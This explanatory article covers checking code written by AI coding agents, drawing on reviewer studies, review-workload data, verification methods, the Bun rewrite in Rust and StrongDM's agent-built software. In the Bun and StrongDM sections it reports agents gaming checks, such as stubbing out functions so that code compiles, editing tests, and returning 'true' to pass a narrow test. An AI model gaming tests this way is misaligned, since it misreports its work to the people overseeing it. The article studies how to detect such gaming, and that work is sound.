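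They coped by taking shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed function names and summaries for anything odd. Several trusted the agent most on the subjects they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The same person admitted that they could not judge Go code well, so reading every line did little to check it.

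Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Practice varied, and one developer read and approved every line because colleagues in meetings would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. But interviews with 17 people cannot show how many faults reviewers miss with each habit.

### An experiment with planted faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting faults in an agent's code. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small tasks each, such as totalling members' charges or building class rosters. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function. The researchers controlled whether the function was correct, silently wrong or visibly broken, and every participant saw each condition twice.

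Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before they could submit their work, their code had to pass a set of hidden checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. The silently wrong code passed them, while the visibly broken code failed and a comment pointed to the problem. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had actually worked, then did three more.

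One function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The agent used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so the function also merged a class ending at ten with another starting at ten. Only one of the 12 people who encountered this defect fixed it. In the billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 people fixed that. A good test was to enter a charge and an equal refund and check whether the total was zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have exposed any defect.

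Across all tasks with silent defects, participants fixed 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| How far the participant got | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk tied to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
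| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect (including one per round by a less direct route) | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone checked something, but most of the losses came because people checked the wrong thing, for instance by asking the agent to "check" its code without naming a risk. In five cases, people had the evidence but misread it. People checked no more often in the second round than in the first, but they were better at choosing what to check and interpreting the results. Feedback, practice, or suspicion may explain the improvement. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them expect a trap. Engineers at work seldom learn so quickly which of their last three approvals were mistakes.

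Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was barely lower when they missed the defect than when they fixed it, and seeing the first round's results did not noticeably lower their confidence. The students tested by Balepur and colleagues rated themselves more accurately, so people may be better at judging their own understanding than whether the code is correct.

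Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Participants rated their thoroughness at an average of 4.14 out of 5 on tasks where they fixed the defect and 3.49 where they missed it. A rating was useful when compared with the same person's usual rating, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. A manager may therefore learn less by asking an engineer "are you sure?" than by asking whether they checked this change more than usual.

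Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairing the defect, so the gap doesn't reflect care alone. But successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which would fit with reading and thinking.

Skill helped as well. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The trend was statistically significant, but the exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

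A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after visibly broken code, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds, reviewers are least alert when an agent has been doing well, which is most of the time for a good agent.

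The success rates are not a reliable guide to how reviewers would do in a workplace. The tasks were short and low-stakes, and the chance of fixing a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. Professionals who know their own system and will be on call when it breaks might do better. They might also do worse, because a third of the laboratory tasks contained a silent defect, and reviewers who only occasionally encounter one have less reason to keep looking. It is probably still true in a workplace that people can run tests, ask questions, feel sure and still miss the defect.

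### More changes than people can read

Laboratory participants could spend as long as they needed on a single function. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

The best measurements of reviewers' workload come from one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes, and it is usually what a reviewer reads. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull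 requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Growth in the number of developers pushed the company's total to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The changes also got longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. The reading time each reviewer needs is

time = (changes × lines per change) ÷ (reviewers × lines read per hour)

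If people read as fast as before, the reading speed cancels out of the comparison, and the time needed grows by

3.1 × (61 ÷ 35) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.6

A reviewer who used to spend five hours a week reading changes would need 18 to read everything with the same care. That estimate uses medians, which only roughly approximate totals. The study's statistical model of individual developers implies that lines per change grew by about 27%, which would make the multiplier 2.6 and the weekly reading 13 hours. Either way, the extra reading would take at least a full working day each week.

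The company did not find that time. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the starting shares describe early 2025, the pull requests at each date divide roughly as follows.

| What human reviewers did | Of 100 in early 2025 | Of 310 in April 2026 |
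|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, which may be as many as one person had the attention to review closely. Silent approvals and changes that no person reviewed made up most of the growth in pull requests. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found no problems, but nobody can tell from the record whether it did. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

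Other counts of human review differ on whether agents' changes get more or less of it than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public GitHub projects in mid-2025, teams merged more than half of agents' pull requests with no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests. But in 40% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's work was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' changes get more independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

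*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that work on AI, gives more cause for concern about the depth of review than about its coverage. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the organisations' pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI use was typically eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others, so a team can keep its review rate steady while its reviewers comment much less.

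### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, declined slightly as review thinned. If thinner review had let many more faults through, that share should soon have risen. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature during the next week or two.

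This is serious evidence against the view that quality will collapse quickly once people stop reading every line. More than two years of data from a real company are better evidence on that point than an afternoon's experiment with planted faults. Reviewers were also still making an effort. After the target was set, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Perhaps human review had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, in which case reducing it would let few additional ones through.

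But a revert, like the rollbacks Google counts, depends on someone noticing the fault and choosing to undo the change, so the revert rate is a product:

revert rate = share of changes with faults × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults undone by a revert

The revert rate can stay the same while more faults go unnoticed. If 4% of changes have faults, and people notice half of those and revert half of the ones they notice, the revert rate is 1%. If 8% of changes have faults, and people notice only a quarter of those and still revert half of the ones they notice, the rate is also 1%. These numbers are invented, but the second case is what one would fear where people read less. Even if only the number of changes grows, 3.1 times as many changes means 3.1 times as many faults reaching customers.

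Revert counts can miss changes that were later undone or repaired. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a separate study of merged pull requests, counts a change as reverted if, within 30 days, a later pull request in the same repository refers to it and has "revert" in its title. That definition would exclude a pull request that restored the 30-second wait under the title "Fix duplicate charges". It would also exclude Microsoft's repair of its gateway servers, which came more than three months after the release that caused the outage.

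He and colleagues accept most of these limits. They say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and that they cannot rule out a decline in quality. They also found that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8 times. The extra fixes might have cleared a backlog of old faults or repaired new ones, and nobody can tell which without the company's issue records. The flat revert rate is good evidence that obvious breakage did not surge, but it is weak evidence about silent defects.

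### A senior engineer's signature

One response to thinner review is to put a more experienced person in charge of it. In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a single week. Fortune (2026) reported that one lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on an internal email and briefing note obtained by the Financial Times, reports that the company had identified a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change.

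Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents under discussion related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In its own post, Amazon attributes even the one incident involving AI tools to an engineering team's error that was unrelated to AI and that the company's systems let spread too far. Last Week in AWS, a blog critical of the company, dates the post to 11 March and notes that it was Amazon's second public correction of the Financial Times in three weeks. Fortune, again relying on the Financial Times, reports that the briefing document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that the reference was later deleted.

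The two accounts conflict less over the code than they appear to, since an engineer who follows an assistant's bad advice can make an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. They do conflict over the rule. Outsiders have only leaked documents and the statements of a company defending its reputation, so they cannot settle whether the rule existed, and the outages are poor evidence about the quality of AI-written code. Amazon's cloud division had already announced a related measure after a smaller outage involving its coding agent Kiro. The Stack reports that the division promised "mandatory peer review for production access" without saying who counted as a peer.

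Other companies may find the sign-off rule attractive whether or not Amazon adopted it, and the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some idea of how many defects it might catch. Suppose an intermediate programmer catches 39% of silent defects and an advanced one catches 57%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.61 × 0.43, or about 26%, so the pair would catch 74%. But the same tidy code and passing tests are likely to mislead them both. If the advanced programmer catches every defect the intermediate one does, the pair catches only 57%, no more than the advanced programmer would alone. The back-to-back classes, which 11 of 12 people missed, suggest that some defects are hard for almost everyone to catch.

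The senior engineer also needs time. One who signs for five colleagues, each producing 44 changes a month as at the company He and colleagues studied, would receive about ten changes every working day. Reviewing them would take nearly two hours a day at 10.8 minutes each, the average for laboratory participants who dealt with a silent defect, and real changes are often larger than one function. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that the reported rule would fall on a workforce reduced by more than 30,000 layoffs since October 2025. One long-standing employee described the daily workload as "untenable". Reviewers under that pressure could easily approve more changes without comment, as those in the study by He and colleagues did.

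A signature would then mainly record who approved the change, which may be useful when something goes wrong but doesn't help reviewers find the fault. Senior reviewers are more likely to catch faults that junior ones miss when they know the particular system. The designer who chose the 30-second wait would probably question the change to 2 at once, whatever their rank. A senior engineer from another team would see one changed number and passing tests, just as the junior engineer did.

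## Checking a change without reading it

A senior engineer who has to sign off on a change to the payment service could count double charges, as the tester did with the simulated bank, instead of reading the diff. A check like this can run on every change, at any hour, and it works as well for a million lines as for one. But somebody or something still has to decide which results are wrong.

### The oracle problem

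Software testers call whatever decides if a program's output is correct an oracle. It can be an expected value in a test, a written specification, an older version of the program, or a person looking at the output. Some oracles are easy to find, since anyone can see that a program has crashed or that a sorted list is out of order. Others are very hard to find. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" when nobody knows the right answer in advance, or when working it out would take enormous effort. A program that forecasts a shop's umbrella sales for next month is an example, because the shop doesn't yet know what those sales will be.

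The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable way to tell right output from wrong. Coding agents make it worse when they write both a change and its tests, because the agent then supplies the oracle for its own work. For example, if an agent writes code on the mistaken assumption that the bank recognises a repeated charge immediately, it will probably also write a simulated bank that does so. The test then passes because the simulated bank contains the same mistake as the code.

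### Tests, withheld scenarios and planted faults

A passing test shows that the program gave the expected output for one input under one set of conditions. If the shop's tests use a bank that always responds within a second, they are good evidence about ordinary payments but no evidence about payments on days when the bank is busy. Whoever writes a test has to understand the requirement well enough to know the correct output, and the system well enough to choose inputs that might cause a failure. Other people can then run the test without understanding either, which makes tests very useful to a team that didn't write the code.

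An agent that can see the tests may write code that handles only the cases in them, or it may edit the tests. A team can guard against this by keeping some test scenarios hidden from the agent and running them only after it reports that it has finished. A pass then shows that the code works on cases the agent could not have fitted it to. This protection weakens each time someone reports a failure to the agent, because the report reveals a little of the hidden scenario. The person who writes the scenarios must also think of the awkward cases and understand the users' needs better than the code.

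To find out how good a set of tests is, a team can plant faults and see how many the tests catch. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out this method, now called mutation testing, in 1978. A tool makes many copies of the program and puts one small fault in each, perhaps turning "less than" into "less than or equal to". It then runs the tests on every copy. Some of the edits turn out to make no difference to what the program does, so they don't count:

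mutation score = faults caught ÷ (edits made − harmless edits)

If a tool makes 200 edits, 20 of them harmless, and the tests catch 150 of the other 180, the score is 150 ÷ 180, or about 83%. The 30 missed faults are more useful than the score, because each one marks a place where a change could break the program without failing a test. When the agent cut the payment service's wait from 30 seconds to 2 on request, every test still passed, and the team took that as good news. If the tool had made the same edit, it would have reported it as a fault the tests missed.

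A high mutation score is evidence only that the tests catch faults a small edit can produce. It doesn't show whether a refund rule is missing, because a tool can't plant a fault in code that nobody wrote. Someone who knows what the program is for also has to review the planted faults that the tests missed and decide which matter.

### Running old and new versions on the same inputs

When an agent is supposed to change how a program works inside without changing what it does, the team can check the new version against the old one. They give both versions the same inputs and look for differences, so nobody has to work out the right answers.

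In October 2026, the makers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, released a checker that looks for certain mistakes in TypeScript programs before they run. They had copied it into their own system from Microsoft's checker. It passed all 51,210 of the language's conformance tests, but Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that such tests "aren't enough" for something so complex. The team therefore took 72 popular projects, deliberately broke their set-up by leaving out components or mixing versions, and required Bun's checker to report the same errors as Microsoft's, at the same line and column. In one project with 16 configurations, the two checkers agreed on all 596 errors.

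Agreement shows that the new version behaves like the old one on the inputs tried, and reproduces any faults the old one had on them. If the two versions differ on a share *p* of all payments, the chance of seeing no difference in *n* random ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. So a team that replays 10,000 payments and finds no difference can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all payments would differ. A shop with a million payments a month could still have about 300 that differ. The calculation assumes that the sample resembles future traffic, but a recording from a quiet week will contain few slow replies.

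People still have to decide which differences are faults. A change from 30 seconds to 2 is meant to alter what happens after a failed charge, so the two versions will behave differently after every failed charge, and comparing them cannot show which is better.

### Proof against a specification

A proof can cover every input. In formal verification, someone states in a mathematical language what a program must do, and a person or an AI constructs a proof that it always does so. A small program called a proof checker then examines each step. Nobody has to read the proof or trust its author, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, however long or plausible it is.

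The person approving the change then has to check the specification and the assumptions behind it. Suppose an agent proves that the payment service never charges an order twice, however the messages are delayed. If the proof assumes that the bank recognises a repeated label at once, when it actually takes 20 seconds, the theorem is true but customers can still pay twice. The approver can skip the proof but has to know about the bank's delay.

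In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, described a case in which AI wrote both the program and the proof. With little human guidance, Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing the new library's compressed output would always return the original data. A program that compressed nothing and returned the data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem alone, so a reader of the specification has to notice what it omits.

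That spring the researcher Kiran Gopinathan tested the library with a large number of malformed files. He found no memory faults in the verified code, but a malformed file could crash the part that reads archives, which nobody had verified. He also found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the software underneath every Lean program, which the proof had assumed was correct. The proof was still a strong result for the parts it covered, but few ordinary business programs have a specification nearly as short as "you get back what you put in".

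### Review by a second AI

At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI reviewers covered most pull requests by 2026. An approval shows that a particular model, with particular instructions, reported no fault. That is weak evidence by itself, but it is easy enough to collect for every line, and AI reviewers do find real faults.

The main concern is that the author and reviewer may make the same mistakes, as people who work separately often do. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students wrote 27 programs from one specification without consulting each other. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Two copies of one model presumably have more in common than two students. Telling the reviewer to assume the code is wrong, or hiding the author's reasoning from it, may help. But the team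 still needs to know what faults the reviewer looks for and how often it finds them. The team could learn this by planting faults in the code, as programmers do to check their tests.

### Why people stopped reading machine code

Programmers already accept vast amounts of machine code from compilers without reading it. When John Backus's team at IBM released its Fortran compiler in 1957, many programmers doubted that its output could match instructions written by hand. Today hardly anyone reads a compiler's output, and people who write payment services could seldom understand it if they did.

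Programmers could stop reading machine code because other people had found ways to check the compiler's translation. A programming language's definition specifies what each program means, so a compiler's output can be checked against it. Many people use the same compiler, so when one of them finds a fault, its developers can fix it for everyone. Researchers also compare compilers' results. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues described Csmith, a tool that generates random programs, runs them through several compilers and looks for results that disagree. It found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested mistranslated some valid program without warning. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, did best, and the faults they found in it were in parts the proof did not cover. Programmers who ignore machine code are therefore relying on imperfect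 compilers that other people have checked extensively.

Most work for agents lacks these supports. "Speed up checkout" has no exact meaning, so the agent must guess whether the shop would accept a few double charges in exchange for speed. A compiler normally gives the same output for the same source, but an agent may write two different programs if asked twice, so its past success is weaker evidence that it will succeed again. An agent with access to the repository can also rewrite the tests used to check its work, which a compiler does not do. Programmers who stopped working in machine code still read the source, where they had written down what they wanted. If nobody reads an agent's code, the only record of what people wanted may be a few sentences in a chat.

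An agent's work is most like a compiler's when it translates an existing program from one language into another, because the old program specifies nearly everything the new one should do.

### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Bun is the largest well-documented case of this kind. It gets over 22 million downloads a month, and many companies run their software on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, directed the rewrite using a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5. The fullest account is his own, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), which also advertises his employer's product.

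Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, not counting comments. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because its code released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well would need a year to translate it into Rust by hand, and said the team would never have done so.

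Sumner began by discussing with Claude, for about three hours, how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Over 11 days in May 2026 he ran about 50 workflows, loops that hand tasks to agents, with around 64 agents working at peak. Within a loop, one agent typically wrote code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner spent most of those days watching the output, and when something went wrong he changed the loop rather than the code.

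The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read it, well over a working year. Sumner reports that the model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

The main check on the new code was the existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript rather than Zig and so could run unaltered on either version. On one type of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.39 million individual checks. When the team's servers first ran it on the new code, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23.

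Each AI reviewer saw only the proposed change and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One reviewer caught a bug in code that had compiled and looked reasonable. The code requested that another component close a connection later but released the connection's memory immediately. The program would have used memory it no longer owned and then released it a second time.

The agents also took shortcuts that no compiler takes. When Sumner asked them to make everything compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and added long comments explaining the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. The fix was easy, but it required someone who was watching and knew that code can compile without working.

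Sumner merged the rewrite on 14 May, after the full test suite had passed on six platforms. He had confirmed that the tests were running and had tried some commands himself. He states that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' claim that some tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements could be true, and altering a test isn't always cheating. One test expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Someone then has to decide whether the program or the test's expected result is wrong, and an agent told to make the tests pass has a reason to blame the test.

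### What passed the tests anyway

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. The full test suite had passed before the merge, so it had presumably missed them. Most came from lines that look alike in the two languages but behave differently. One Zig line both added a file to a list and checked the result. Rust leaves the matching line, including the step that adds the file, out of the version that users receive, so some web pages stopped updating properly as their developers edited them. Developers' test builds of Bun still worked.

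A careful reader could easily have spotted another fault. An agent had used 64 as a temporary stand-in where the Zig program used 2,048, with a comment saying so, and the number had stayed. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit.

Rust's compiler also couldn't confirm that all of the new code was safe. A programmer can mark a stretch of Rust as "unsafe" to allow operations the compiler can't confirm are safe, and must then ensure that they are correct. A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an audit that counted 13,365 unsafe blocks in the new code. It estimated that about 9,300 could be removed and some 4,000 would have to stay, many of them where Bun calls libraries in other languages. The audit also found errors in functions labelled safe, and recommended fixing those first.

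Anyone can check the count with a single search command. The estimate of what could be removed is less certain. AI wrote the audit, and two AI classifiers independently judged the largest groups of blocks, with an adjudicator settling their disagreements. The figures for the smaller groups are estimates. In July Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of the word "unsafe", covering roughly 4% of the Rust code. That is a large improvement on Zig, which has no such marker to search for. But one wrong operation inside an unsafe block can corrupt memory that the rest of the code relies on, so somebody has to understand those blocks even if the compiler accepts them.

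### The critics and Sumner's answers

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, questioned whether the tests could show that a million lines of unreviewed Rust worked correctly. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he pointed out that the same suite had failed to catch the bugs in the Zig version that Sumner gave as his reason for leaving Zig. Kelley has plainly fallen out with Sumner, and much of his post criticizes Sumner as a manager, but his objection to the tests doesn't depend on that.

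Part of the answer is that in May the suite only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, so an old fault that survived the move did not count against the translation. Sumner was also relying on Rust's compiler and the AI reviewers to find memory errors. But Kelley is right that a suite with gaps will miss new faults wherever it missed old ones, and the 19 regressions are evidence of gaps. Sumner had conceded the day before that a change this large was bound to cause regressions.

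Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether the team fuzzed the Zig version, which means feeding it many unusual inputs and watching for crashes. Sumner writes that the team had been doing this day and night. Kelley says that the whole Bun team had told him on calls that they fuzzed nothing. Both accounts can be true only if they refer to different periods or parts of the program. After the merge, the team added fuzzing for every component that reads a file format. Sumner reports 100 billion runs and about 15 proposed fixes, which humans review. Fuzzing usually checks little more than whether the program crashes, so it can miss wrong answers.

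In *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, Liu argued that nobody should run code they don't understand, because when it fails they won't know where to look. He noted that two bots had approved the merge, but the only human reviewer listed had not yet looked at it. He argued that AI translates individual functions faithfully but misses the rules that hold across the whole program, which may exist only in its author's head. He said tests would not reveal this, and he expected short-term success followed by baffling failures months later.

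Sumner wrote that he had checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies and had read "a lot of the code" himself, with the Zig and Rust side by side, but he did not claim to have read everything. He also argued that anyone who understood the old code would understand the new, since the agents had kept its structure almost line for line. This is a good answer to Liu for the first version. In Naur's terms, the people who had built the program still had its theory in their heads, and the translation gave them little new to learn. Bun is therefore poor evidence for delegating to people who never had the theory. Gergely reached much the same conclusion in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing that anyone who wants to repeat the rewrite needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite.

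The answer may weaken as agents add to the code. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated contributor on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, reports that the project had over 5,000 open pull requests in all by mid-August. In one month the bot made 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". New features have no Zig original, so neither the old program nor the old theory can help anyone judge them.

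Lockwood and Piirainen also doubted that the rewrite was finished. The team had promised a release for 7 July and then repeatedly postponed it. Lockwood thought the $165,000 left out the cost of running the tests and all the work since the merge. He guessed that at $10,000 a day the total was nearing $800,000, though he had no accounts to base this on. He acknowledged that the Bun team had never claimed the $165,000 covered everything. Piirainen took the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the rewrite had not yet delivered the promised safety.

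### From Claude Code to the stable release

The Rust version went into wide use before any stable release. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since 17 June. Sumner wrote that startup was 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version not yet on general release and the names of 563 Rust source files.

That is a demanding test, but of only one program. Claude Code uses some parts of Bun heavily and others hardly at all, and because the same company makes both, its developers can get faults fixed quickly. A test by an outside firm therefore adds evidence. Prisma, which hosts applications, had found that Bun's database connections stopped working without an error message after a paused machine woke up. It also had a script that exposed a memory leak. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the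 Rust version handled the same failures perfectly.

Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on 20 August 2026, after Piirainen had published his complaint. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release fixed more than 2,900 issues. Every change to Bun must now pass 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. Those tests are valuable because neither Bun's programmers nor its agents wrote them.

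Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list fixes for 202 issues, at least 15 of them labelled as regressions introduced in 1.4.0. Requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. On Macs, Bun could not find some addresses on private networks, and a command that should have deleted a folder and its contents failed. The notes do not trace any of these to the translation, and version 1.4 also contained many new features and a rewritten web server module, so some faults probably have nothing to do with Rust. By 10 October the team had released version 1.4.3, which fixed another 166 issues.

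These numbers are hard to judge because nobody has a comparable human rewrite. Users did not report the collapse that some had feared, but Liu had predicted trouble about six months on, under rare combinations of load and timing, and version 1.4.3 came out less than five months after the merge. The case shows that one engineer who knew the program and had a strong independent test suite could replace it without reading most of the replacement. It also shows that the checks missed faults that users found.

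Paul Dix, a software executive quoted by Willison (2026), argues that people should not dismiss the result just because Bun "had an oracle to compare against". He argues that AI can produce and refine very complex software for anyone who can "build a verification system". For a new product, however, building that system is the hard part.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's databases and servers, so an undetected defect could let in the wrong person. In February 2026, it described a "software factory" that a team of three had started the previous July. Its rules barred humans from writing or reviewing code. People wrote specifications and scenarios, and AI agents worked on the code until it satisfied them.

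The team says it soon ran into the limits of ordinary tests, because an agent could pass a narrow test with code that always returned "true". So it turned to scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from beginning to end, and often kept them outside the code that agents could see. A model judges each run, because an outcome like "the new employee gets access to the right files" has no exact expected value to check against. The team also measures what share of all the runs would probably satisfy the user, which it calls satisfaction.

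The satisfaction percentage doesn't show how serious the failures are. If 970 runs in 1,000 satisfy the judge, satisfaction is 97%, whether the other 30 contain clumsy wording or give strangers access to the payroll. Somebody also needs to test the model acting as judge. When Sumner's agents disagreed about what Bun should do, they could check by running the Zig version, but StrongDM's new products had no earlier version to check against.

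The company did have existing systems to copy for the services its products connect to. Its agents built imitations of six, including the workplace tools Slack and Jira, so that they could run thousands of scenarios without disturbing the real services. The team aimed to make each imitation work with the client software that programmers already use for the real service. That software provides an outside standard for the imitation, but the imitation may still miss behaviour that neither the documentation nor the client software reveals. For example, a copy of the shop's bank made this way might well accept repeated charges at any speed.

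Willison, who had seen the factory at work in October 2025, found it the most ambitious use of agents he had met, and was struck that a security company of all firms would ship unreviewed code. He regarded the central problem as proving that software works when agents write both the program and the tests, and thought that the hidden scenarios were a promising answer. He was less sure about the cost. StrongDM had suggested that a team spending under $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer had room to improve, which is around $20,000 a month. A post from CodeX, a centre at Stanford Law School, put the other objection in its title, *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*

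StrongDM's account describes its method in detail but gives no defect rate that outsiders could compare with the rate for reviewed code. Bun's users can at least look up 19 regressions and the list of fixes in each release. A StrongDM customer who wants similar assurance would need to see the scenarios, learn who wrote them, and find out how often the judge passes runs it should fail.

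## Containing and repairing a bad change

Some faults got past even Bun's large test suite, so operators have to plan for unforeseen errors. They can limit what a change can affect, detect harm early, and undo the change. They can prepare these measures without knowing what the error will be, which is especially useful to people who have not read the code.

Suppose the payment service's new 2-second wait causes 60 double charges an hour. About 30 occur before anyone suspects a fault, and the team then takes two hours to restore the old setting:

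double charges = charges before anyone notices + (charges per hour × hours to undo) = 30 + (60 × 2) = 150

If only 5% of payments use the new setting, it causes 3 double charges an hour. The team still sees 30 before it suspects anything, which now takes ten hours. The two hours of repair then add only 6, for a total of 36. Applying the setting to all payments but cutting the repair to ten minutes would give a total of 40. Only better monitoring can reduce the first 30.

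### Permissions and private copies

When an agent asks a cloud service to do something, it presents a credential, often a long string of characters called a token. The service checks which actions the token allows, and on which systems, and refuses everything else. An agent that works on the shop's checkout page needs to read the code and save its own edits, but it doesn't need to issue refunds or delete customer records, so the shop can give it a token that doesn't allow those actions.

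Restricting an agent's permissions is more reliable than giving it instructions. An agent may fail to follow the instruction "do not touch the live database", but it cannot delete anything with a token that the database rejects. Permissions are also more reliable than a list of forbidden commands, because an agent can usually get the same result with a command that is not on the list.

The agent still needs somewhere to try things. The team can give it a private copy of the system, with its own database, invented customers, and credentials that work nowhere else. If the agent deletes everything there, the team can make another copy. But Microsoft found with its load tests that a trial is only as informative as the copy is realistic.

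### Release to a few users first

In a staged release, the old and new versions run side by side. The team sends perhaps 5% of users to the new version and compares the two groups' errors, response times and completed orders. If nothing looks wrong after an hour or a day, the team raises the share to 25%, then 50%, then 100%.

Some faults appear only when the change applies to a large share of traffic. In the payment example, the bank could handle 500 requests a second, and a few minutes of failure left 3,000 charges waiting to retry. With 5% of those charges on the 2-second wait and the rest on 30 seconds, the shop would send 170 requests a second. With 25%, it would send 450, and the bank would still recover. With 50%, it would send 800 and keep the bank overloaded. Even then, the team would discover the fault only if the bank happened to fail during the rollout.

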